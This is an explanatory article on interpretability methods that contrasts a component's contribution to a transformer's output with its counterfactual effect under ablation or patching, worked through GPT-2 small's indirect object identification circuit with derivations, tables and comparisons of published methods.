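# Contribution to an output versus counterfactual effect on it in interpretability

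## Two questions about one component

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Much of their work involves measuring how much a part matters for a particular output. Some methods divide up a value that the network computed and give each part its share. Others replace the part, run the network again and record how much the value changes.

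Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the model has to produce the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. One of the parts they found is attention head 9.9, which adds a vector late in the model's computation that raises the score for "Mary". We can ask two questions about this head: how much of the score for "Mary" comes directly from its vector, and how much the score would fall without the head.

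The head's *contribution* is what it wrote, and its *effect* is how far the score would fall if the head were removed. The two numbers would be equal if the rest of the model behaved exactly as before without the head. Usually it doesn't, because later parts of the model take the head's output as part of their input, so their outputs can change too.

### How the model arrives at a score

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Twelve layers then add further vectors to the one at each token position. This running sum is the residual stream. At the last position, where the model predicts the next word, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the final state as a plain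 sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} m_l$$

A component is anything that adds its output to this sum, as in Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Each component takes the sum so far as input and adds its own term, so components influence one another through the stream. Their terms can oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reversed each other in five of seven open model families, though not in GPT-2.

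An attention head moves information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all, and "9.9" means layer 9, head 9, counting from zero. One part of a head's computation determines which positions it attends to. It compares a query vector, computed from the current position, with key vectors from the current and earlier positions, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The other part determines what the head copies. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix and adds the results in proportion to the weights. At the last position of the example sentence, head 9.9 attends mostly to "Mary" and copies the name forward.

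An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (each entry is a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. Since the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, a single neuron can also count as a component.

The model normalises the final vector before reading off its prediction. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and so on every component. If one component is removed, the divisor changes and rescales what all the others wrote. Many analyses therefore freeze the divisor, holding it at its value in the clean run (the forward pass on the actual input, with nothing replaced). With the divisor frozen, everything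 from the sum to the score is linear.

The last matrix, the unembedding, holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Projecting the normalised vector onto the direction for "Mary" gives the *logit* of "Mary", its raw score. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities.

### Why the logit difference

A single logit has no natural zero. Add 1 to every logit and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Researchers therefore tend to work with the logit difference, which in the IOI task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Any constant cancels, and so does the denominator of the softmax, so that

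$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John}).$$

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 IOI sentences. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give another reason to prefer the logit difference. The residual stream is a sum, and the logit difference corresponds to one direction in it, up to normalisation, so a component can easily add a fixed amount, say 1, to the logit difference whatever the other components do. Adding a fixed amount to a probability is harder, because the same increase of 2 logits may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

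The measure also gives zero to a head that raises "Mary" and "John" equally, perhaps because the sentence calls for a name. That suits a study of how the model chooses between the names, but it would be a serious mistake in a study of how the model knows that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the difference can grow because the logit for "John" fell, even if the logit for "Mary" did not rise, and they advise looking at the separate logits as well.

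### Taking a component out

Testing what would happen without head 9.9 requires replacing its output with something, because the next layer needs a vector as input. *Ablation* means replacing a component's output to remove the information in it, and *patching* means replacing it with the component's output from another run. The terms overlap, and many authors treat them as synonyms. Three kinds of replacement, or reference value, are common.

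Zero is the easiest value to implement, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is arbitrary, and they found the results noisy. A head may put out roughly the same vector on every input, and later components may depend on that constant part. Setting the output to zero removes that part together with the information of interest. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines a natural but incorrect implementation that zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together, so it never isolates the intended head. On a copying task, the effects from this version had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

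A component's average output over a set of inputs keeps what is constant across them and removes what varies, so the choice of inputs determines what is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice.

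The third choice is the component's output on one other input. The stand-in is then a vector the component really produces, and the experimenter can choose which fact to change. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for IOI. Swapping the roles of the two names, so that Mary does the giving, picks out components that track who the indirect object is and where the name appears. Changing all the names, with none repeated, picks out everything relevant to the task. The method misses components that respond identically to both sentences. Results from a single replacement sentence are also erratic, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 different prompts.

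An effect is always relative to a reference value, so the statement "removing the head lowers the logit by 1.2" is incomplete without one. The choice of reference value can also change conclusions about whole groups of components. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the score of a proposed mechanism changed with the method of ablation.

### The parts of the IOI circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the model, some components and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of the classes detect that "John" has occurred twice. The other four come up again and again in the literature on contribution and effect:

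- **Name movers** (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) look at "Mary" from the last position and copy the name into the output.
- **S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) steer the name movers' attention away from "John". They do their work mainly by changing where other heads look.
- **Negative name movers** (10.7 and 11.10) also look at "Mary", but write in the opposite direction and lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model large losses when it is wrong.
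- **Backup name movers** do little of this job in the clean run and take it on when the name movers are ablated.

The evidence that name movers copy names includes a test of their copying matrices as well as their attention patterns. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position early in the model, applied a head's copying matrix, converted the result to logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in over 95% of cases for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

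GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and a task with two names and one right answer is about as simple as a language task gets. That simplicity is also why researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it again because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work has described a mechanism to compare with.

### Which way the sign runs

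An effect here is always the value in the clean run minus the value after ablation:

$$\text{effect} = \text{value}_{\text{clean}} - \text{value}_{\text{ablated}}$$

A positive effect means the component supported the value. Ablating a name mover lowers the logit difference, so name movers have positive effects by this measure, while head 10.7 has a negative effect because ablating it raises the difference. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, subtracts in the same order.

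Several of the most cited papers subtract in the opposite order. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda both define the change as ablated minus clean, so a helpful component gets a negative number. Wang et al. mostly describe drops and increases, but they once say that heads that help the model have a "negative effect" on the logit difference.

In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head writes 0.5 towards the correct token, and ablating the head changes the token's logit by −0.2. In the convention used here, the head has a contribution of 0.5 and an effect of 0.2. Changes elsewhere in the model make up for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the 0.5 a "direct effect", but it is a contribution in the sense used here because they obtain it from the clean run alone, by projecting the head's output onto the token's direction.

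### Two measures of "importance"

Gaps like this one also occur in real models. McGrath and colleagues computed both numbers for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on prompts about facts. Ablation gave the smaller number for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to give the larger one, because removing a layer destroys what it wrote and may also break later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes another case, in a study of heads that retrieve information from long texts. One group of heads wrote as strongly towards or against the correct answer as the heads that the method selects, yet ablating that group did not degrade performance. The paper measured performance by the overlap between the model's text and the correct answer, which is coarser than the logit and may have missed some of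 the lost contribution.

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on a component's contribution or on the effect of intervening on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls head ablation the strongest method available for establishing causal relationships. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) rejects patching for finding the heads that resolve a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. Patching an earlier head that detects the conflict makes the conflict disappear, so that head looks like one that helps resolve it. These positions are compatible, because a result can depend on a head without being produced there. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses contributions to rank heads and interventions to test them, and does not assume that the contributions add up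 to the effect of intervening.

The difference matters because people act on these numbers, often calling both "importance". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes patching as the usual way to estimate the importance of components when building a circuit, while Ferrando and colleagues put both kinds of measure under the heading "Model Component Importance". Work on editing facts inside a model has used patching to locate where the model recalls them. Safety claims can draw on both numbers at once. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use patching to find the circuit for a task, then feed the model inputs designed to fool it, look for components with large negative contributions to the right answer, and call those components vulnerable. Measuring the effect of such a component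 takes another experiment, in which it is disabled to see whether the model then gets the answer right.

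## Contribution: dividing up a value that was computed

The score for "Mary" is one of many numbers that GPT-2 small computes when it processes a sentence. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a pre-activation, which is the input to its nonlinear function. Each attention head computes a match score for every pair of positions it compares. A researcher can pick any of these numbers as a target and ask which components contributed to it.

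Suppose the target has the value $v$ in the clean run. A decomposition gives each component $k$ a number $c_k$ such that

$$v = \sum_k c_k + r,$$

where $r$ is whatever belongs to no component, such as a learned constant. The number $c_k$ is the *contribution* of component $k$ to $v$. This definition fixes what the terms have to do together. It leaves open how to find them, and if the target depends on the components in a nonlinear way, there are many ways to do so.

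The linear case is easy. If the model computes $v$ by projecting the residual stream $x$ onto a fixed direction $d$, and $x$ is the sum of the components' outputs $z_k$, then component $k$ contributes $c_k = \langle z_k, d\rangle$. For a neuron's pre-activation, $d$ is the neuron's column in the first matrix of its MLP layer, and the normalisation before that layer is held fixed.

Match scores are harder to divide up because they multiply a query vector by a key vector. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) point out in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that such a score can be divided in two ways. It is a sum over the components that wrote at the key's position if the query vector is held fixed, or over those that wrote at the query's position if the key vector is held fixed. Each sum equals the whole score, so combining them into a single list requires choosing how much weight to give each side.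 Chen and colleagues trace credit from a logit back to the input tokens, and they split the credit that reaches a head equally among its queries, its keys and the values it copies, though nothing in the model requires an equal split.

### Direct logit attribution, step by step

The best-known contribution is a component's share of a logit, or of a logit difference. Researchers call it direct logit attribution, and Chen and colleagues credit it to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. The derivation starts from the sum of all component outputs at the last position, $x = \sum_k z_k$. Let $u$ be the unembedding direction for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Write $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, and $g$ and $b$ for the learned vectors with which the final normalisation rescales (entry by entry, written $\odot$) and shifts its result. Then

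$$\text{logit difference} = \Big\langle u,\; g \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + b \Big\rangle .$$

1. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so $x - \bar{x} = \sum_k (z_k - \bar{z}_k)$.
2. Freeze $\sigma$ at $\sigma^*$, its value in the clean run. Dividing by $\sigma^*$ and multiplying by $g$ are then linear operations, and they pass through the sum.
3. Projection onto $u$ is linear too, which leaves one number per component:

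$$c_k = \frac{\langle u,\; g \odot (z_k - \bar{z}_k)\rangle}{\sigma^*}, \qquad \text{logit difference} = \sum_k c_k + \langle u, b\rangle .$$

The last term is the remainder $r$, which also includes the bias vectors that attention layers add, since these belong to no single head. Chen and colleagues drop such constants. A single logit has no natural zero, so they subtract the average unembedding direction over the vocabulary from the token's own, a correction that a logit difference doesn't need.

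Freezing $\sigma$ introduces no error on the actual input, since $\sigma^*$ is the divisor the model used, but it gives no component credit for the divisor. A head that writes a long vector in a direction irrelevant to the two names has a contribution of zero, even though it makes the divisor larger and so shrinks the other components' contributions.

The same steps can split one component's contribution into smaller parts. With the attention weights frozen, the contribution of head 9.9 splits into a part copied from "Mary", a part copied from "John", and so on. An MLP layer's contribution splits into one part per neuron. The parts always add up to the original contribution because every step is linear.

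### Information flow routes: importance without a sign

Direct logit attribution divides a single number. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, divide a vector, the state of the residual stream after each block of the network. They define the importance of each term by how close it lies to the total. For a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)},$$

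where $\|\cdot\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A term close to the total scores high. A term that lies further from the total than the total's own length scores zero. Importances are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose $z_1 = (3, 0)$ and $z_2 = (-1, 0)$, which sum to $(2, 0)$, a vector of length 2. The vector $z_1$ is at distance 1 from the total, so its proximity is $2 - 1 = 1$. The vector $z_2$ is at distance 3, which gives $2 - 3 = -1$, and the formula cuts this off at 0. The importances are therefore 1 and 0. If we instead measure how far each vector reaches along the total, with $\langle z_j, y\rangle / \langle y, y\rangle$, we get signed shares of 1.5 and −0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, but only the signed shares show that $z_1$ overshot the total and $z_2$ pulled it back.

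A larger overshoot breaks the formula. The vectors $(5, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ also sum to $(2, 0)$, but each is further from the total than the total's length, so both proximities are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. With dozens of terms, it is unlikely that every proximity will be 0, but a large vector still scores zero whenever the other terms offset enough of it.

To build a graph, Ferrando and Voita start from the final state at the last position, keep each incoming term whose importance exceeds a threshold (0.04 for their IOI graph), move to the states those terms came from, and repeat. The graph shows the most important routes but doesn't divide up the logit, because each importance refers to the whole vector at one node and the formula doesn't use the predicted word. Using prompts with three different names, Chen and colleagues measured how much credit a name's position received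 for predicting that name and for predicting another name. Information flow routes gave 7.2% in both cases. Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, which starts from a particular word, gave 23.9% for the same name and 8.7% for another.

This trade-off is reasonable for Ferrando and Voita because they wanted to know which parts of a model contribute to its output on any text, including text that has no prepared right and wrong answers.

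### Contextual decomposition: what one part yields alone

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final sum. Much of a component's output reaches the logit through later layers, so tracing it means going through nonlinear operations. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CD-T, which extends an older one for recurrent networks. CD-T splits an activation into a relevant part β and the rest γ, with $x = \beta + \gamma$. At every later operation, it computes a new β and γ that sum to the operation's true output. Terms that depend only on β go to the new β, and all others go to the new γ. The source can be any component and the target any later activation.

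For a linear layer $Wx + b$ the only puzzle is the bias $b$, which depends on neither part. CD-T divides it in proportion to the sizes of the two outputs:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b .$$

This rule is meant to stop the bias from changing the relative sizes of β and γ. It does so when the two outputs and the bias point in the same direction. With $W\beta = 3$, $W\gamma = 1$ and $b = 2$, the results are 4.5 and 1.5, still three to one. If $W\gamma$ is −1 instead, the results are 4.5 and −0.5, and the ratio of their magnitudes rises from three to nine. Hsu and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic adjustment. Leaving the bias in a remainder, as in direct logit attribution, would be just as consistent.

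In an attention head, the linear rule first splits the queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$ into their β and γ parts. Then, leaving out the mask that hides later positions,

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_\beta &= k_\beta^{\top} q_\beta / \sqrt{d_k}, & s_\gamma &= (k_\beta + k_\gamma)^{\top}(q_\beta + q_\gamma)/\sqrt{d_k} - s_\beta,\\
p_\beta &= \text{softmax}(s_\beta), & p_\gamma &= \text{softmax}(s_\beta + s_\gamma) - p_\beta,\\
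o_\beta &= p_\beta\, v_\beta, & o_\gamma &= (p_\beta + p_\gamma)(v_\beta + v_\gamma) - o_\beta .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $s$ is the match scores, $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, $p$ is the attention weights, and $o$ is the head's output before its last matrix, which the linear rule handles. In each row, the relevant part is the value computed from β alone, and the γ part is the true value minus that. Multiplying out the match score gives four products, and the two that combine a β part with a γ part, $k_\beta^{\top} q_\gamma$ and $k_\gamma^{\top} q_\beta$, both go to γ.

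If β plays no role in the match scores, $s_\beta$ is zero everywhere. The softmax's outputs always add up to 1, so $p_\beta$ then spreads the attention evenly over all positions. Suppose a head at the tenth token puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary", and an earlier component supplied part of the vector at "Mary" without affecting the match scores. With the attention weights frozen, that component gets credit for 0.9 of what it supplied. By the equations above, it gets credit for 0.1, and the other 0.8 goes to γ.

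Cross terms can also keep the contributions of separate heads from summing to the target. For any one choice of β, the two parts sum exactly to the target. But Hsu and colleagues run the procedure once per head, with a different head as β each time. If two heads each add 1 to a query and 1 to the matching key, the product is $(1+1)(1+1) = 4$. Each head alone yields 1, and the remaining 2 is in γ both times, so the heads' contributions sum to only 2.

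Hsu and colleagues write that β should be the part of the activation assumed to have a counterfactual effect on the task, which often means its deviation from the mean over some set of inputs. The mean then becomes γ. They rightly compare this decision to choosing an ablation method, because the decomposition now depends on a reference value. If a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 on average and by 2.5 on the present input, direct logit attribution assigns it a contribution of 2.5. Measured from the mean, its contribution is 0.5, and such contributions add up to the difference between the actual value and the value that the average outputs would give. On two of their three tasks, circuits built with the mean as reference tended to reproduce more of the model's performance than circuits built with zero, but on IOI the two were comparable.

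When the target is the model's output, CD-T keeps the sign of β's contribution. When the targets are activations inside the network, Hsu and colleagues rank the sources by the L1 norm of β divided by the L1 norm of γ, which discards the sign. Unlike clipping at zero, this still gives a strongly opposing head a high rank. They report that CD-T was especially good at finding the negative and backup name movers of the IOI circuit. They also report that, when its rankings were compared with circuits earlier researchers had found by hand for three tasks, the average area under the ROC curve was 97%, where 50% is chance.

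### How many ways to split a nonlinear value

The arithmetic is clearest for a single neuron. Imagine one that squares its input, and two components that supply 2 and 1. The output is $(2+1)^2 = 9$, made up of 4 from the first component alone, 1 from the second alone, and a cross term of 4. There are at least three defensible ways to divide the 9:

| Rule | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
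| The first gets what it yields alone, the second the rest | 4 | 5 |
| Write the square as input × input and freeze one factor at 3 | 6 | 3 |
| The first gets every term it takes part in | 8 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 9. CD-T follows the first row when the first component is β. Methods that freeze attention weights or other factors follow the second. The third gives the first component the amount the output would fall if that component's input were zero. We could not find out which row is right by observing the model more closely, since we already know everything about this neuron.

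Contribution scores also depend on the choice of units. Ferrando and Voita note that MLP blocks generally score higher than attention heads in their graphs, as one would expect when each head is a small part of its attention block and the MLP block stays whole. With importances, splitting one component can even change the score of another. If two components each write $(2, 0)$, for a total of $(4, 0)$, each has an importance of 0.5. If the second is instead described as two neurons that write $(5, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, the proximities are 2, 3 and 0, so the first component's importance drops to 0.4, although the network is doing the same computation. Signed shares don't have this problem. The neurons get 1.25 and −0.75, which sum to the second component's original 0.5, and the first component keeps its 0.5.

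Signed shares have a different weakness, which is that they become very large when large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel. Contributions of 10 and −9.9 sum to 0.1, and dividing by that sum gives shares of 100 and −99. A method that passes credit back through many layers multiplies such shares together, so a few paths end up with scores far larger than the logit. Chen and colleagues prevent this by keeping the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. For the earlier example of $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, this rule gives 0.94 and −0.31 instead of 1.5 and −0.5. The scores are stable and keep their signs, but they now add up to 0.63 instead of 1.

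### Attribution graphs and relevance patching

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced and which a companion paper applied to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, get around the nonlinearity of MLP layers by replacing those layers. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP layer from a large set of features. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their clean values. Between one feature and the next, everything is then linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

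$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the weights of all linear paths between them, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The pre-activation of $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. This is the definition of contribution from the start of the section, applied to every active feature in the network as well as to the logits.

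The sum is exact because the graph includes error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder's features miss in the MLP outputs and have no inputs of their own. These errors can be large. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model replaced the MLP layers without any correction, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of a varied set of prompts. In another example, a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from even though the sum was still exact.

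How the value is divided also depends on the units used. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", two graphs decomposed the same forward pass of the same model. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a chain of seven successive Copenhagen features, while the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder put all of them into features at layer 1.

Relevance patching, or RelP, comes from a tradition of explaining image classifiers by passing a fixed amount of "relevance" back from the output to the input. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules for transformers. Normalisation divisors and attention weights are treated as constants, as is the factor $\Phi(x)$ by which an activation function such as GELU multiplies its input $x$. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the relevance is halved. The squaring neuron shows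 why. Its gradient at an input of 3 is 6, so multiplying gradient by input assigns 12 and 6 to the two components, which add up to twice the output of 9. Halving gives 6 and 3. The rules are generally meant to keep relevance from being lost or created on its way back. Some optional rules for linear layers have other purposes, such as favouring positive contributions over negative ones.

Up to this point the result is an ordinary decomposition, with relevance $a\,\rho$ for a component with activation $a$ and coefficient $\rho$. RelP then changes the formula. It multiplies $\rho$ by the difference between the component's activation on another input and its activation on the actual one:

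$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{actual}})^{\top} \rho .$$

The score now uses a reference value, and it is no longer additive. The terms $a_{\text{actual}}\,\rho$ add up to the value being explained, but the terms $a_{\text{other}}\,\rho$ need not add up to any particular value. The score is an estimate of an effect. If the first input of the squaring neuron changes from 2 to 0, the output falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The plain gradient gives an estimate of −12, and RelP gives −6. (With this order of subtraction, a helpful component scores negative, whereas its effect, clean minus ablated, is positive.) In the paper's tests on IOI prompts, RelP's estimates for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of actual patching, compared with 0.006 for the gradient method. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

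| Method | Held at clean values | Reference value | Sign | What the terms add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | final normalisation divisor | none | kept | the logit or logit difference, apart from a constant |
| Information flow routes | attention weights, divisors | none | lost by clipping | 1 at each node |
| CD-T | no attention weights | usually a mean activation | kept at the output, lost when ranking inner nodes | the target, for one β and its γ |
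| Attribution graphs | attention weights, divisors | none | kept on edges | each feature's pre-activation, counting error nodes |
| RelP | attention weights, divisors, factors inside activation functions | activation on another input | kept | no fixed total |

Freezing the attention weights leaves out why a head attended where it did, which Ameisen and colleagues list among the main limitations of their graphs.

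### Why adding up proves little

An exact sum does not show that a decomposition has found the true shares. The sum for GPT-2 small has 157 terms, counting heads, MLP layers and the embedding. Dividing the average IOI logit difference of 3.56 equally among them also gives an exact sum, but it assigns about 0.023 to every term, so head 9.9 gets the same share as a head that ignores names. More generally, we can turn any decomposition that adds up into another by moving an amount from one component to a second. Both direct logit attribution and equal division give an exact sum, but direct logit attribution is better because each term depends only on what the component wrote and on the direction the model reads.

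Published methods disagree in practice. On the three-name prompts described above, information flow routes gave a name 7.2% of the credit for its own prediction, and UNPACK gave it 23.9%. Chen and colleagues also ran two versions of relevance propagation on these prompts. The version that passes relevance through the attention weights gave 54.5%, and the variant that holds the weights constant gave 73.9%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth can settle the matter, but argue that their own numbers at least have a definite meaning because they follow from two stated assumptions about how transformers are built. That is fair, but the equal thirds and the factor of 0.8 are further choices, and they can report only that their results were stable across the alternatives they tried.

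*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found similar disagreement between RelP and a gradient-based method that starts from the same difference in activations. On the same examples, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits they selected for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (components in both circuits divided by components in either) of 0.23. The gradient method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

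Even agreement on a component's share would not establish that the model needs it. Chen and colleagues found that components in layer 0 received high credit on IOI prompts and kept it on prompts where no name repeats and the task does not arise. Components from the known IOI circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the credited ones 30 to 70 percentage points less often on those prompts. The layer 0 components did supply part of the values, but they supply it on every prompt, much like a constant. Chen and colleagues could tell the two groups apart only by comparing against a second set of inputs.

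Conversely, a feature with zero activation has zero contribution, since $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is zero. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known people and facts suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, yet the graph omits them by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about a famous name with prompts about an invented one.

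For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues use an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by perturbing features in the original model. Their adjusted copy of the model matches every activation on the prompt exactly, but may not compute them in the same way. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the copy and the original were still similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers.

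## Effect: what changes when a component is replaced

Researchers measure an effect when they test an attribution graph by perturbing features. Causal inference provides exact definitions of effects. Applying these definitions to a transformer also gives an equation that relates the effect of removing a component to its contribution.

### The network as a causal model

In a structural causal model, some variables are set from outside the model and fixed functions compute the rest. McGrath and colleagues treat a language model this way. The prompt is set from outside, the components' outputs are the computed variables, and the network's own computations are the functions. An intervention, written $\text{do}(Z = z')$, replaces the function that computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$. Other variables can then change only if they depend on $Z$.

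Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains that the direct effect of a drug is hard to estimate from ordinary experiments because it requires knowing how the same patient would behave both with and without treatment. A network is more convenient to study this way because a researcher can run it on the same prompt as often as necessary and fix any activation at any value. The difficulty, as McGrath and colleagues note, is that its internal variables have no obvious meaning.

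### Total, direct and indirect effect

Let $v(x)$ be the value of interest on prompt $x$, such as the logit difference. Component $k$ puts out $z_k$ in the clean run, and we replace this with $z'_k$. Write $m$ for the clean outputs of all the other components, and $m'$ for their outputs after the replacement, once the model has recomputed everything downstream. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= v(x) - v\big(x \mid \text{do}(Z_k = z'_k)\big),\\
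\text{direct effect} &= v(x) - v\big(x \mid \text{do}(Z_k = z'_k,\; M = m)\big),\\
\text{indirect effect} &= v(x) - v\big(x \mid \text{do}(Z_k = z_k,\; M = m')\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, we replace the component but hold all the others at their clean outputs. To measure the indirect effect, we keep the component's clean output and give the others the outputs they would have had after its replacement.

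This definition of the indirect effect follows Pearl. McGrath and colleagues instead take the other components' values from a run on a different prompt, which also introduces changes unrelated to component $k$.

In general, the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so its direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when treated, because they then take both. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated to untreated. In linear models, this reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

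The last step of a transformer is nearly linear. If we freeze the final normalisation divisor, the logit difference is a sum of the components' contributions, and no component's term multiplies another's. The two effects therefore add up exactly, however nonlinear the layers in between are.

### The equation that links contribution and effect

In the clean run, the logit difference is $v = \sum_j c_j + r$, where $c_j$ is the contribution of component $j$ and $r$ is a constant. After the replacement, it is $v' = \sum_j c'_j + r$, with the divisor still frozen at its clean value. Components that don't receive anything from $k$ contribute the same in both runs, so they drop out when we subtract:

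$$
\underbrace{v - v'}_{\text{total effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{c_k - c'_k}_{\text{direct effect}} \;-\; \sum_{j \text{ after } k} (c'_j - c_j).
$$

The total effect is the component's contribution, minus the contribution of its replacement, minus the sum of the changes in later contributions. McGrath and colleagues call that sum the compensatory effect. The indirect effect is the negative of that sum.

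Suppose component A contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, a later component B contributes 0.5, and all the others together contribute 1.0. When we set A's output to zero, B's contribution rises to 1.7 and the others' contributions stay the same.

| Run | A | B | Others | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| A at zero, the rest held at clean outputs | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
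| A at zero, the rest recomputed | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| A at its clean output, B at its output from the row above | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

A's direct effect is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, the same as its contribution. Its total effect is only 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, because B, which is downstream, adds 1.2 when A is replaced. A's indirect effect is 3.5 − 4.7 = −1.2. It is negative because B writes less when A is present, which lowers the logit difference.

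A vector of zeros contributes nothing, so under zero ablation $c'_k = 0$ and the direct effect is exactly $c_k$. McGrath and colleagues derive this result for a slightly simpler form of normalisation, and it explains why Rushing and Nanda call a number from the clean run alone a "direct effect". Direct logit attribution therefore measures a counterfactual effect, the amount by which the logit difference would fall if the component wrote nothing and every other component stayed the same. Because the final sum is linear, we can subtract the component's contribution without a second run.

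This question is about an artificial state that the model never reaches by itself. In the second row of the table, A's output is gone, but B still writes 0.5, which is its response to a stream that contains A's output.

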